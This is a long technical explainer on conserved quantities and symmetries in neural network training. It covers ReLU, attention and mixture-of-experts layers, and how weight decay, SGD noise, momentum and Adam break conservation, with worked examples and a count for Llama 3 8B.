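The number of pieces also depends on the architecture. A skip connection adds a layer's input to the output of a later layer. In a three-layer linear network with one unit per layer, adding a skip connection reduces the number of pieces from four to three. With all constants set to 1, the minima satisfy w₃·(w₂·w₁ + 1) = 1 instead of w₃·w₂·w₁ = 1. The product w₂·w₁ can now be zero, when w₃ = 1, which joins two of the original pieces.

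These exact counts are for linear networks. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues point out that symmetry does not relate all the points of a minimum, and that connections between separately trained networks may have causes other than symmetry. Two such networks usually compute slightly different functions, so no symmetry that leaves the function unchanged can turn one into the other.

Symmetries can bring separately trained models closer together. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) took pairs of separately trained transformers, transformed one of each pair to resemble the other without changing what it computes, and measured the loss along the straight line between them. Reordering units alone often left a barrier of high loss. When they also rotated the model's internal vectors and matched up the attention heads, they found lines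 with little or no barrier, both for image models and for GPT-2 language models. Much of the apparent distance between these models therefore came from their different positions along symmetry orbits. Symmetry alone does not predict the low loss along the remaining distance, which is an experimental finding.

Fine-tuned models often need no such matching. Neyshabur and colleagues reported in 2020 that low-loss straight lines connect models trained from the same pretrained weights. But in 2023, Juneja and colleagues found fine-tuned language models that were not connected in this way and that generalised differently.

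### Directions that are flat only near one solution

Beyond the first layer of a ReLU network, a unit's inputs are outputs of other ReLUs, so they are never negative. If the unit's incoming weights and bias are all negative, its output is always zero, and the unit is called dead. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) notes that small changes to such a unit's incoming weights and bias have no effect. Changing its outgoing weights has no effect either, because they multiply zero. A dead unit with three incoming weights, a bias and two outgoing weights therefore has six flat directions, while rescaling alone would give one.

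These directions are flat only locally, because a large enough increase in the bias would switch the unit on. In a randomly initialised network, the chance that a given unit beyond the first layer is dead in this sense is at least 1/2^(n+1), where n is the number of units in the previous layer. This lower bound is 1/16 for three units but less than one in a million for 20, so it is informative only for narrow networks.

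The opposite case is a group of ReLU units that are on for every input. Each passes its value through unchanged, so the group behaves like part of a linear network, and any invertible matrix close to the identity can mix its units. Ten such units have 100 flat directions instead of ten. While they all stay on, gradient flow also conserves the quantities that link pairs of units, which it normally doesn't do with ReLU. These quantities start to change once a unit switches off for some training example.

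Dead and always-active units both give rise to what *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) calls hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the function but are neither reorderings nor rescalings. The paper estimates how common hidden symmetries are in several architectures, using 5,000 random weight settings for each. They become rarer as networks get wider and more common as they get deeper.

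Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe more general sources of flatness in trained networks:

- If several ReLU units are on for exactly the same training examples, one can mix them like units that are always on.
- If one unit's output is always twice another's, the next layer can lower its weight on the larger output by 1 and raise its weight on the smaller by 2, and the effects cancel.
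- If the later layers depend only on the sum of two values, one can raise the first value and lower the second by the same amount.

They look for these patterns on the training data, and a pattern that holds there may not hold on other inputs. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x − 5) is dead if all the training inputs lie between 0 and 4, so its outgoing weight w can have any value without affecting the training loss. At x = 6, however, the unit adds w to the output. The flat direction therefore depends on the data, and the network's output at x = 6 depends on a weight that training never changed.

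Two networks with equal loss can also compute different functions on the training data itself, since one may do better on some examples and worse on others. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. It is zero only if the two networks agree on every training example, but it does not constrain their outputs on other inputs.

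### Directions that are flat only on the training data

The simplest example of a data-dependent flat direction is a linear model with two inputs:

f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Suppose pretraining has left the weights at (0, 5), and fine-tuning uses only the input (1, 0), with a target of 3. The loss is ½(w₁ − 3)², which does not depend on w₂. Its gradient is (w₁ − 3, 0), so fine-tuning moves w₁ from 0 to 3 and leaves w₂ at 5.

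| Input | Output before fine-tuning | Output after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 8 |

The model's output for the input (0, 1) stays at 5 even though the fine-tuning data do not include this input. The derivation in the previous section still applies, because adding any number to w₂ is a symmetry of this particular loss. The generator of this symmetry is (0, 1), which is also the gradient of w₂, so gradient flow conserves w₂. Gradient descent with finite steps also conserves w₂ exactly, because the derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is zero at every step. Weight decay, however, would shrink w₂.

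Moving along the flat direction of an architectural symmetry changes no output for any input. In the two-weight network, knowing that Q = 3 is not enough to determine what the network computes, because the curve w₁² − w₂² = 3 contains weights for every value of the product w₁·w₂. In the linear model, by contrast, w₂ is the output for the input (0, 1). The objection that conserved quantities give no information about behaviour is therefore much stronger when the quantities come from architectural symmetries.

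Zhao and colleagues used this difference in a 2022 paper. Averaging the outputs of several models can make predictions more robust, but not if the models lie on the same orbit of a function-preserving symmetry, because such models give the same output for every input. Zhao and colleagues therefore generated the models with data-dependent transformations, and in preliminary experiments the combined models resisted certain adversarial attacks better.

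Data-dependent flat directions can easily outnumber the architectural ones. In 2018, Cooper proved that for networks with more weights than training examples, the set of solutions that fit every example exactly usually has a dimension equal to the number of weights minus the number of examples. For example, a ReLU network with 19 inputs, 50 hidden units, one output and no biases has 1,000 weights. By this count, fitting 100 examples would leave about 900 flat directions, and rescaling accounts for 50 of them.

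But a constant of this kind depends on the fine-tuning data. If the input is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), the gradient has a small component along w₂. Gradient flow then conserves w₂ − 0.1·w₁, and the weights stop at about (2.48, 5.25), so the answer to (0, 1) rises from 5 to about 5.25. If fine-tuning includes (0, 1) itself with a different target, no conserved quantity prevents the old answer from changing.

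In a deep network, a direction that is flat when fine-tuning begins may not stay flat, because the direction of the gradient for a given input changes as the weights change. In the linear model, by contrast, the gradient for the input (1, 0) points along w₁ whatever the weights are.

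## What is conserved in ReLU networks and transformers

A network's architecture determines which quantities gradient flow conserves on every dataset, so we can list them before training starts. A ReLU layer has one conserved quantity per hidden unit, an attention head can have thousands, and a layer with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, has none.

### What makes a list complete

If gradient flow conserves Q, it also conserves every function of Q, such as Q² or 5Q + 1, but these add no information. A useful list of conserved quantities therefore contains only independent ones, meaning that no quantity's gradient is a linear combination of the others' gradients. The list is complete if every other smooth conserved quantity is, at least locally, a function of those on it.

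Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, gave the first proofs that some well-known lists of conserved quantities are complete. They used the count described earlier, which is the number of weights minus the number of directions in which training can move them, including by switching between datasets. If the known list has that many quantities, it is complete. They also wrote a program to do this count for a given network, and they found no unknown quantities in the ReLU architectures they tried.

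Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, take a more direct route, which they illustrate on the two-weight network, written as f(x) = abx. Suppose gradient flow conserves some function h(a, b) on every dataset. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (bx, ax), and training can only move the weights along this direction. The gradient of h must therefore be perpendicular to it for every input x:

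bx·∂h/∂a + ax·∂h/∂b = 0

Dividing by x leaves a condition on h alone:

b·∂h/∂a + a·∂h/∂b = 0

So h stays the same when the weights move in the direction (b, a). A curve that keeps following this direction has constant a² − b². Since h is also constant along each such curve, a² − b² is the only independent conserved quantity.

The word "locally" in the definition matters even here. The curve a² − b² = 3 has two separate branches, one through (2, 1) and one through (−2, −1), and h can have a different value on each. For example, let h be (a² − b²)² where a > |b| and 0 elsewhere. Gradient flow conserves this h, which is 9 at (2, 1) and 0 at (−2, −1), although a² − b² is 3 at both points.

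The steps are the same for a larger network, but removing x from the condition is much harder. Tran and colleagues do it by extending each layer's formula to complex numbers. Some terms become infinite at certain complex inputs, and terms that become infinite at different inputs cannot cancel each other. Each must therefore be zero on its own, which gives conditions without x.

### Feedforward layers

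A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The simplest feedforward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network conserves the imbalance derived earlier, ‖w_in‖² + b² − ‖w_out‖². Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that these imbalances form a complete list of conserved quantities for networks with one hidden layer, provided that no two units switch on and off at the same boundary. They did not settle the question for deep ReLU networks. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) showed that a block with one hidden layer conserves exactly one imbalance for each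 hidden channel, however many pixels the image has.

**GELU and SiLU** look like ReLU with its corner rounded off. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Tran and colleagues proved that a feedforward layer with either activation conserves only constant functions, such as h = 7, which do not depend on the weights.

A single unit with output a·σ(bx) shows why. The condition on h becomes

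σ(bx)·∂h/∂a + a·x·σ′(bx)·∂h/∂b = 0.

If σ is ReLU and the unit is on, the two coefficients are bx and ax. Every input then gives the same condition as in the two-weight network, so one quantity is still conserved. With GELU, the ratio between the coefficients depends on the input. For b = 1, the coefficients are about 0.84 and 1.08a at x = 1, but 1.95 and 2.17a at x = 2. If a is not zero, the conditions at these two inputs can both hold only if both derivatives of h are zero. The theorem shows only that nothing keeps the imbalance of a GELU unit fixed, not how fast it changes.

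**SwiGLU.** Many recent language models, including Meta's Llama models, use a layer with three matrices:

f(x) = A·(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit computes an ordinary linear value from its row of C and multiplies it by a gate computed from its row of B. A factor applied to the row of C passes straight through to the output, where the matching column of A can undo it. The conserved quantity of unit i is therefore

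‖column i of A‖² − ‖row i of C‖².

Tran and colleagues proved that there are no others. In particular, no conserved quantity involves the gate weights B.

Transformers and many image networks also have skip connections around their blocks. Marcotte and colleagues showed in 2025 that these do not change the conserved quantities within each block. The added input does not depend on the block's weights, so it does not change the gradient of the block's output with respect to them. But a skip connection prevents the last matrix of one block from pairing with the first matrix of the next. The later matrix also receives the signal that bypassed the earlier one, so it cannot simply undo the earlier matrix's changes. Marcotte and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of residual networks, no conserved quantity involves only these two matrices.

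### Attention heads

An attention head lets each token, a word or piece of a word, collect information from other tokens. Let X be a matrix with one row per token. The head uses matrices Q and K to compute a query and a key for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key scores how relevant the second token is to the first. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, computed with a matrix V, and an output matrix O returns the result to the main stream of data:

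softmax(XQKᵀXᵀ)·XVOᵀ

Q and K appear only in the product QKᵀ, and V and O only in VOᵀ. Both pairs therefore have the invertible-matrix symmetry, and gradient flow conserves

QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO.

If the head has size 128, so that each query, key and value is a list of 128 numbers, each of these symmetric matrices contains 128·129/2 = 8,256 separate quantities.

In 2025 Marcotte and colleagues proved that this list is complete for a layer with a single head. Real layers have many heads and add their outputs, and it remained open whether gradient flow also conserves something that links different heads. Tran and colleagues derived conditions that rule this out. Nguyen and Montúfar pointed out that the published argument did not justify its last step, which concludes from these conditions that the list is complete, and gave a separate proof. Their proof applies near weight settings where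 the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same product QKᵀ.

Their proof also covers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This saves memory when a model generates text. Any change to a shared key matrix now has to be undone in all the query heads of its group at once, so the group has a single conserved matrix for its queries and keys, and another for its values and outputs:

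Σᵢ QᵢᵀQᵢ − KᵀK and VᵀV − Σᵢ OᵢᵀOᵢ

The sums run over the heads in the group, so four heads that share their keys and values have a quarter as many conserved quantities as four separate heads.

Attention as described so far ignores word order. The original transformer added a fixed vector to each token to encode its position. Tran and colleagues note that this only shifts the inputs, so the conserved quantities stay the same.

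Rotary position encoding, which most leading language models now use, removes nearly all of the query-key quantities. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between tokens at positions p and q then depends on

Q·R^(p−q)·Kᵀ,

where R is the rotation for one position. A matrix inserted next to Q can cancel against its inverse next to K only if it commutes with R, and the only matrices that do so turn or scale each pair of coordinates separately. Turning a pair gives no conserved quantity, just as the rotation in the 2×2 linear network gave none. Scaling gives one, the total squared size of the two matching columns of Q minus that of the same two columns of K. A head of size 128 therefore keeps 64 query-key quantities out of 8,256. The encoding does not affect V and O, which keep their full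 list.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feedforward networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes to the output. The gate multiplies a matrix W, which has one row per expert, by the input to get a score for each expert. A softmax then turns the scores into shares.

For SwiGLU experts, Tran and colleagues found that each expert keeps its own imbalances. The gate also conserves the sum of the rows of W, a vector with one entry per input coordinate, because adding the same vector to every row does not change the softmax. In practice, models usually save computation by running only the k experts with the highest scores. The same quantities are conserved if k is at least 2. If k is 1, the chosen expert always has a share of 1, so the gate receives no gradient and W never changes under gradient flow.

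Some models compute each expert's share by dividing its sigmoid score by the total of all the sigmoid scores. Tran and colleagues state that the same list applies to these models, but this cannot be right for the sum of the rows. Two experts with scores of 0 and 2 would have shares of about 36% and 64%. Adding 2 to both scores changes the shares to about 47% and 53%, which changes the output. Gradient flow could conserve the sum only if this shift left the output unchanged. The experts' own imbalances do not have this problem.

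### From the parts to the whole network

Every conserved quantity of a part is also conserved in the whole network, because if a change to a layer's weights preserves the layer's function, the rest of the network receives the same input. Nguyen and Montúfar proved a general version that covers networks of any depth and the two thin matrices that LoRA adds to a model. The lists above therefore hold for each layer of a full transformer under gradient flow.

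Putting the lists together may still not give a complete list for the network. Marcotte and colleagues gave a small counterexample in 2025, a network with two ReLU blocks, each with a skip connection:

y = x + u·ReLU(v·x), followed by f(x) = y + s·ReLU(t·y)

The blocks have the imbalances u² − v² and s² − t². But if all four weights are positive, the output is (1 + uv)(1 + st)·x for positive x and simply x for negative x. The weights affect the function only through one number, so training can move them in only one direction at each point, and 4 − 1 = 3 independent quantities must be constant. A suitable third one is

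ln(u + v) + u²/2 − ln(s + t) − s²/2.

Under gradient flow, the terms in u and v grow at exactly the same rate as those in s and t. The conserved quantity combines weights from both blocks, so it can't be found by studying either block separately.

The example has only one input. Marcotte and colleagues counted the conserved quantities numerically for two-block networks with more inputs and found no extra ones. They also proved that in residual networks, and in single-head transformers without normalisation, any conserved quantity that depends on only one block's weights is already on that block's list, so any quantity missing from the combined list must depend on the weights of several blocks.

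Nguyen and Montúfar identified a condition, compositional identifiability, under which the list of conserved quantities is complete. The condition is that two weight settings give the same function for the whole network only if they give the same function for every part. They used it for the attention result above, with the products of the matrices as the parts. They also obtained a complete list for a large class of deep networks whose activations are powers, such as z² or z³. With the activation zʳ, the imbalance becomes ‖w_in‖² + b² − r·‖w_out‖², because scaling the activation's input by a scales its output by aʳ. Deep linear networks fail the condition because many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

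Nobody has proved a complete list for a full transformer. The 2025 proofs omit normalisation layers, and the complex-number method of Tran and colleagues does not extend easily to stacked layers. Normalisation introduces square roots, and stacked attention layers produce functions such as e^(1/x), which are too irregular near zero for the argument to work.

A common transformer design violates the condition. In Llama and many similar models, each block normalises its input, and a last normalisation comes before the output layer. If we multiply the vectors that represent the input tokens, and the last matrix of every block, by the same positive number, the data passed between blocks grows by this factor everywhere. Each normalisation removes the factor, so the model's output stays the same even though every block's output has changed. By the scale rule in the earlier table, gradient flow therefore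 conserves the total squared size of all these weights, apart from the effect of the tiny constant inside each normalisation. Because this quantity combines weights from across the whole model, it does not appear in the list of conserved quantities for any single block.

### A count for a real model

For example, Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with 14,336 SwiGLU units each. Each attention layer has 32 query heads of size 128, divided into 8 groups, and uses rotary position encoding. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions.

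| Part of the model | Calculation | Conserved quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | 8,256 × 8 groups × 32 layers | 2,113,536 |
| SwiGLU units | 14,336 × 32 layers | 458,752 |
| Query and key matrices | 64 × 8 groups × 32 layers | 16,384 |
| Output softmax | one per input coordinate | 4,096 |
| Total | | 2,592,768 |

The query-key row combines grouped queries with rotary encoding, a case that neither Tran and colleagues nor Nguyen and Montúfar treat. Its quantities follow from the same scaling argument, in which we multiply one pair of columns in the shared key matrix by *a* and divide the matching pair in all four query heads by *a*. The last row comes from the shift symmetry of the softmax. Marcotte and colleagues showed in 2025 that this symmetry gives exactly one conserved sum per input coordinate.

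In total, there is about one conserved quantity for every 3,100 weights. More than four fifths of these quantities come from the value and output matrices. Without rotary encoding, the query and key matrices would contribute just as many.

This count includes only the known conserved quantities of the separate parts. Normalisation layers add one imbalance per coordinate, because each layer multiplies every coordinate by a learned number, and the matrices applied to the result can undo a change in that number. With 65 normalisation layers, this adds about 266,000 quantities and raises the share to just under 0.04%. There may be other conserved quantities that nobody has found.

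Even one conserved quantity can matter, as in the two-weight network, but by this count the model's conserved quantities restrict gradient flow in less than 0.1% of the dimensions of weight space.

### Tests on small transformers

Conserved quantities drift in real training, where steps are finite. A step with learning rate τ changes a conserved quantity h only by an amount proportional to τ², because the gradient of h is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the gradients stay bounded, the average drift after k steps of stochastic gradient descent is at most a constant times τ²k.

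Tran and colleagues tested this prediction on four small transformers, two for images and two for text. For each setting, they trained ten models from different random starts, using stochastic gradient descent without weight decay.

| Data | Model | Training | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 6 layers, width 256 | 300 passes, full dataset at each step | 0.0007 |
| ImageNet-1K images | 12 layers, width 192 | 5 passes, batches of 1,024 | 0.003 |
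| Penn Treebank text | 12 layers, width 192, 4 experts | 300 passes, full dataset at each step | 0.00005 |
| WikiText-103 text | 12 layers, width 192, 4 experts | 15,000 steps, batches of 48 | 0.00001 |

For each quantity, they measured the change since the start of training relative to its initial value. They report that this drift grew linearly with the number of steps and rose with the learning rate, as predicted, for attention with and without rotary encoding, SwiGLU layers and expert gates. For comparison, they tracked similar quantities that gradient flow does not conserve, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK instead of QᵀQ − KᵀK. On ImageNet-1K and WikiText-103, these changed much more, while the conserved quantities stayed close to their starting values. The paper plots the drift but does not give numerical values for it.

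The comparison matters because slow, steady drift is weak evidence of conservation on its own. A quantity that is not conserved also tends to drift steadily at first, but in proportion to τk instead of τ²k. The learning rates were very small, especially for text. Over the whole WikiText-103 run, τ²k is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the theory predicts hardly any drift unless the gradients are very large.

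The results for the expert gates are harder to interpret. According to the theorem, gradient flow conserves the sum over experts for each input coordinate, but the paper's appendix describes the tracked quantity as the sum over coordinates for each expert. The same linear drift also appeared in tests with normalised sigmoid gates, which have no conserved sum.

Marcotte and colleagues tested the dependence on the learning rate more directly in 2025. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, with ten random starts at each rate. The drift of the imbalance in the network's first block grew in proportion to the square of the learning rate. These runs were short, but Nguyen and Montúfar found that some conserved quantities drift considerably further when a small language model trains for 20,000 steps.

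## How real training breaks conservation

Practical training differs from gradient flow in several ways, each of which can change quantities that gradient flow would conserve. It shrinks the weights slightly at each step, moves in finite steps, and estimates the gradient from random batches of data. It usually also adds momentum and gives each weight its own step size. The resulting changes in the conserved quantities can differ greatly in size.

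### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a pull towards zero to gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) − λθ

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. In the two-weight network, the loss still changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate, while decay shrinks each of them in proportion to its size. The imbalance Q = w₁² − w₂² therefore follows dQ/dt = −2λQ, which gives

Q(t) = e^(−2λt)·Q(0).

The imbalance of every ReLU unit shrinks by the same factor, as does every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV. For the layer before a softmax, gradient flow conserves a sum that is linear in the weights, so this sum shrinks at half the rate, as e^(−λt).

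Decay has this effect because it does not share the symmetry of the loss: moving along an orbit leaves L unchanged but changes the total squared size of the weights. For the two-weight network with output factor c = w₁·w₂, this total is √(Q² + 4c²), which is smallest when Q = 0. This total also sets the network's learning speed. The starting points (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) had speeds of 5 and 16.25, but if fitting the data keeps c at 2, weight decay brings both down to about 4. A smaller Q also brings the hyperbola closer to the origin, which may weaken the barriers that stop weights from changing sign.

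The change is exactly predictable, since e^(2λt)·Q(t) stays constant. In 2025 Marcotte and colleagues proved that any quantity conserved under weight decay is a quantity conserved without decay, evaluated at the weights multiplied by e^(λt). Tran and colleagues cite this result as their reason for leaving weight decay out of their analysis.

The reverse holds for sums, norms and imbalances, but not for every conserved quantity. Without weight decay, the toy network w₁·exp(2w₂)·x conserves w₂ − w₁². Decay shrinks w₂ and w₁² at different rates, which leaves the network with no conserved quantity.

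### Finite steps

Under gradient flow, the weights move along a surface on which the conserved quantity is constant. A finite step is a straight line tangent to this surface at its starting point. If the surface is a flat plane, as for the softmax sum, a step of any length stays on it. If it is a sphere, as for weights before a normalisation layer, every step ends outside it. If it is a hyperbola, the step can increase or decrease the conserved quantity.

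For the two-weight network, let g₁ and g₂ be the slopes of the loss. One step of gradient descent changes the imbalance to

(w₁ − ηg₁)² − (w₂ − ηg₂)² = Q − 2η(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂) + η²(g₁² − g₂²).

The symmetry makes the middle term zero. Since g₁ = e·w₂ and g₂ = e·w₁, where e is the error, the step multiplies Q by 1 − η²e². Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the target is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 1, so the first step moves the weights to (1.9, 0.8) and lowers Q from 3 to 2.97. Later steps change Q less because the error shrinks. By the time the network outputs 1, Q is still about 2.96.

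Kunin and colleagues derived the general formula, including weight decay. After n steps, the imbalance of a unit is

Qₙ = (1 − ηλ)²ⁿ·Q₀ + η²·Σᵢ (1 − ηλ)^(2(n−1−i))·(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²)ᵢ,

where i runs from 0 to n − 1, and g_in and g_out are the gradients for the unit's incoming and outgoing weights at step i. The first term is what remains of the starting imbalance. The second adds up differences in gradient size, with the most recent steps counting most. The formula is exact for gradient descent without momentum, and it also holds for random batches if g is the gradient of the batch.

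Halving the learning rate quarters the drift per step, but training then needs twice as many steps to make the same progress, so the total drift halves. The bound that Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 implies that if the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the step number, and the gradients stay bounded, then the drift stays limited however long training lasts. In a transformer that classifies film reviews, they also found that the drift of the query-key quantities in one attention head over 50 steps grew with the square of the learning rate.

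### The VGG-16 test

Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 18 million weights. They trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes. Training ran for 100 passes through the data, with batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. They used four strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.001.

Individual weights moved erratically, but the sums, norms and imbalances followed smooth curves that matched the equations almost perfectly. The norms of weights before a normalisation layer only grew without weight decay, but could rise or fall at different stages of training when it was used. Strong enough weight decay drove the imbalances exponentially towards zero.

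For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, Kunin and colleagues counted 12,751 combinations of weights whose change during training they could describe: 8,323 imbalances, 4,227 norms and 201 softmax sums. The count of softmax sums seems too low, because it includes one per class plus one for the biases, whereas the shift symmetry gives one for each of the last layer's 1,024 inputs. Even with this correction, the number of combinations is less than 0.1% of the number of weights.

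Only the softmax sums could be predicted before training, because they depend just on their starting values and the weight decay. To predict the norms and imbalances, the researchers had to add up gradient sizes recorded during the same training run. The test therefore confirms how the norms and imbalances change, but the equations could not have given their final values in advance.

### How fast normalised weights turn

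For a weight vector w before a normalisation layer, finite steps and weight decay always work against each other:

d‖w‖²/dt = −2λ‖w‖² + η‖g‖²

Each step pushes the weights outwards, and decay pulls them back in. The two effects cancel when ‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η). A step has length η‖g‖ and is perpendicular to w, so at this point it turns the vector by about

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ) radians.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree per step.

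Because the length of w does not affect the network's output, the effective size of a step is the angle through which it turns w. Under gradient flow, the starting length would affect the turning speed throughout training. A vector twice as long has half the gradient, and a sideways step of a given length turns it through half the angle, so it turns at a quarter of the speed. In practice, the length drifts until the turning speed depends only on the learning rate and the weight decay, not on the starting length.

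### Noise from random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. The loss on each example has the same symmetry as the total loss, so every batch gradient is still perpendicular to the generator. Gradient noise therefore cannot push the weights directly along a flat direction, but it does affect the conserved quantities through the squared gradients in the finite-step formula, which do not average to zero even when the noise does.

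Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out where this drift leads. For the imbalance of a unit, noise contributes on average

dQ/dt = (η/S)·(V_in − V_out),

where S is the batch size. V_in and V_out measure how much the gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights vary from example to example.

Suppose a unit's incoming weights are large and its outgoing weights are small. The gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, so it is small and varies little, while the gradient for the outgoing weights varies a lot. V_out is then larger than V_in, and Q falls. If the outgoing weights are much larger than the incoming weights, Q rises. Ziyin and colleagues proved that for the common continuous symmetries, each orbit generally has exactly one balance point, and that noise moves the weights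 towards it wherever on the orbit they started.

In the two-weight network, suppose that for x = 1 the target is 3 half the time and 1 the other half. The best output is 2, which the weights (2, 1) already give, so gradient flow on the average loss would not change them. But if SGD uses one example at a time, the error is close to 1 or −1 at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step lowers Q by about 0.01%, so Q halves in about 7,000 steps. The output keeps fluctuating around 2 while the weights move along the valley from (2, 1) towards (1.41, 1.41).

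Here noise and weight decay lead to the same point, but this is not so in general. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, d_x inputs and d_y outputs, and suppose that the inputs and the label noise are spread equally in all directions. Noise then balances each hidden unit where

‖w_in‖²/d_x = ‖w_out‖²/d_y.

With 40 inputs and 10 outputs, the squared size of the incoming weights ends up four times that of the outgoing weights, whereas weight decay pushes the two towards equal sizes. For weights before a normalisation layer, noise only increases their size, so they have no finite balance point without weight decay.

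Ziyin and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks from the same starting weights with SGD and with full-batch gradient descent. SGD reached the predicted balance, while gradient descent ended more than an order of magnitude away from it. In theory, finite steps without noise also lead to a balance point, but the researchers found that SGD reaches it much more easily. They also trained a tanh network, which has the symmetry only approximately, to reproduce 40 noisy values. After 10,000 steps, the hidden layer had the predicted structure under SGD but a completely different one under gradient descent.

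Movement along flat directions also changes the curvature of the loss. In a small matrix factorisation task, SGD diverged when it started with a learning rate of 0.008, but remained stable at that rate after 5,000 steps at 0.001, because noise had moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley. On other data, the loss can be sharper at the balance point than at the starting point.

The speed of this drift is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The drift stops if the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Ziyin and colleagues consider exact fits irrelevant to large language models, which train on far more text than they can fit. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may be different, since a large model can often fit every example.

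### Momentum

Momentum adds part of each past step to the next one, which gives the weights a kind of inertia. In the limit of small steps, the gradient then sets their acceleration:

θ″ + τθ′ = −∇L(θ)

The dashes stand for derivatives with respect to time, and τ is a friction constant. In the equation for an imbalance, the gradient terms cancel as before, which leaves

Q″ + τQ′ = 2(‖w_in′‖² − ‖w_out′‖²).

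Q can therefore change whenever the incoming and outgoing weights move at different speeds, however small the steps.

In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with r hidden units loses all r of its conserved quantities when training uses momentum. Using computer calculations, they also found none for deeper ReLU networks trained with momentum. For a two-layer linear network with few enough hidden units, momentum reduces the number of conserved quantities from r(r + 1)/2 to r(r − 1)/2, or from three to one when r = 2.

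The remaining conserved quantity is new and comes from Noether's theorem, which applies again once momentum gives the weights inertia. The Lagrangian includes the kinetic energy ½‖θ′‖², which stays the same when we rotate the hidden units into each other but not when we rescale them. Rotations therefore produce a conserved quantity, while rescalings no longer do. This quantity is the weights' total angular momentum multiplied by e^(τt). If the weights start at rest, it stays zero, as total angular momentum does under gradient flow.

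Even when conservation is not exact, the drift can be slow. With strong friction, the weights follow nearly the same path as under gradient flow. In the VGG-16 experiments, Kunin and colleagues found that a momentum of 0.9 mostly sped up the changes. With a momentum of 0.99 and a weight decay of 0.005, the softmax sums oscillated around zero. According to their equation, each full oscillation takes about 290 steps.

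### Adam and Muon

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate.

In the example above, the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 2). The first Adam step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (1.9, 0.9) and lowers Q from 3 to 2.8. The table compares this with gradient descent.

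| Learning rate | Change in Q, gradient descent | Change in Q, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.2 |
| 0.05 | −0.0075 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.0003 | −0.02 |

The gradient is perpendicular to the generator, but the vector of its signs, which Adam's update roughly follows, generally is not. Halving Adam's learning rate therefore only halves the change in the conserved quantity at each step. Since training then needs twice as many steps, smaller steps do not reduce the total drift.

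In 2025 Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradient's components, in the limit of small steps. In the two-weight network, it conserves |w₁| − |w₂| instead of w₁² − w₂². Starting from (2, 1) with a target of 1, the weights stop at about (1.62, 0.62), whereas gradient flow would take them to about (1.82, 0.55). In the study's numerical tests on larger linear networks and attention layers, the possible sign vectors spanned the whole weight space, which leaves no conserved quantity.

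Adam breaks conservation because it gives each weight its own step size. If an optimiser divided the whole gradient by a single changing number, small steps would follow the same path as gradient flow at a different speed. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) uses this distinction to sort optimisers. In a product of two matrices, rotating the hidden units does not change the function. With gradient descent, rotating the starting weights in this way rotates the whole training path, so the network learns the same function. This does not hold for Adam, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after it.

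Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as exactly the same function, although one had its query and key matrices rotated within each head. With Adam, the two diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, they differed only through the effect of tiny numerical errors. So Adam conserves fewer properties of the starting weights than gradient descent does, but the function it learns depends on more of them.

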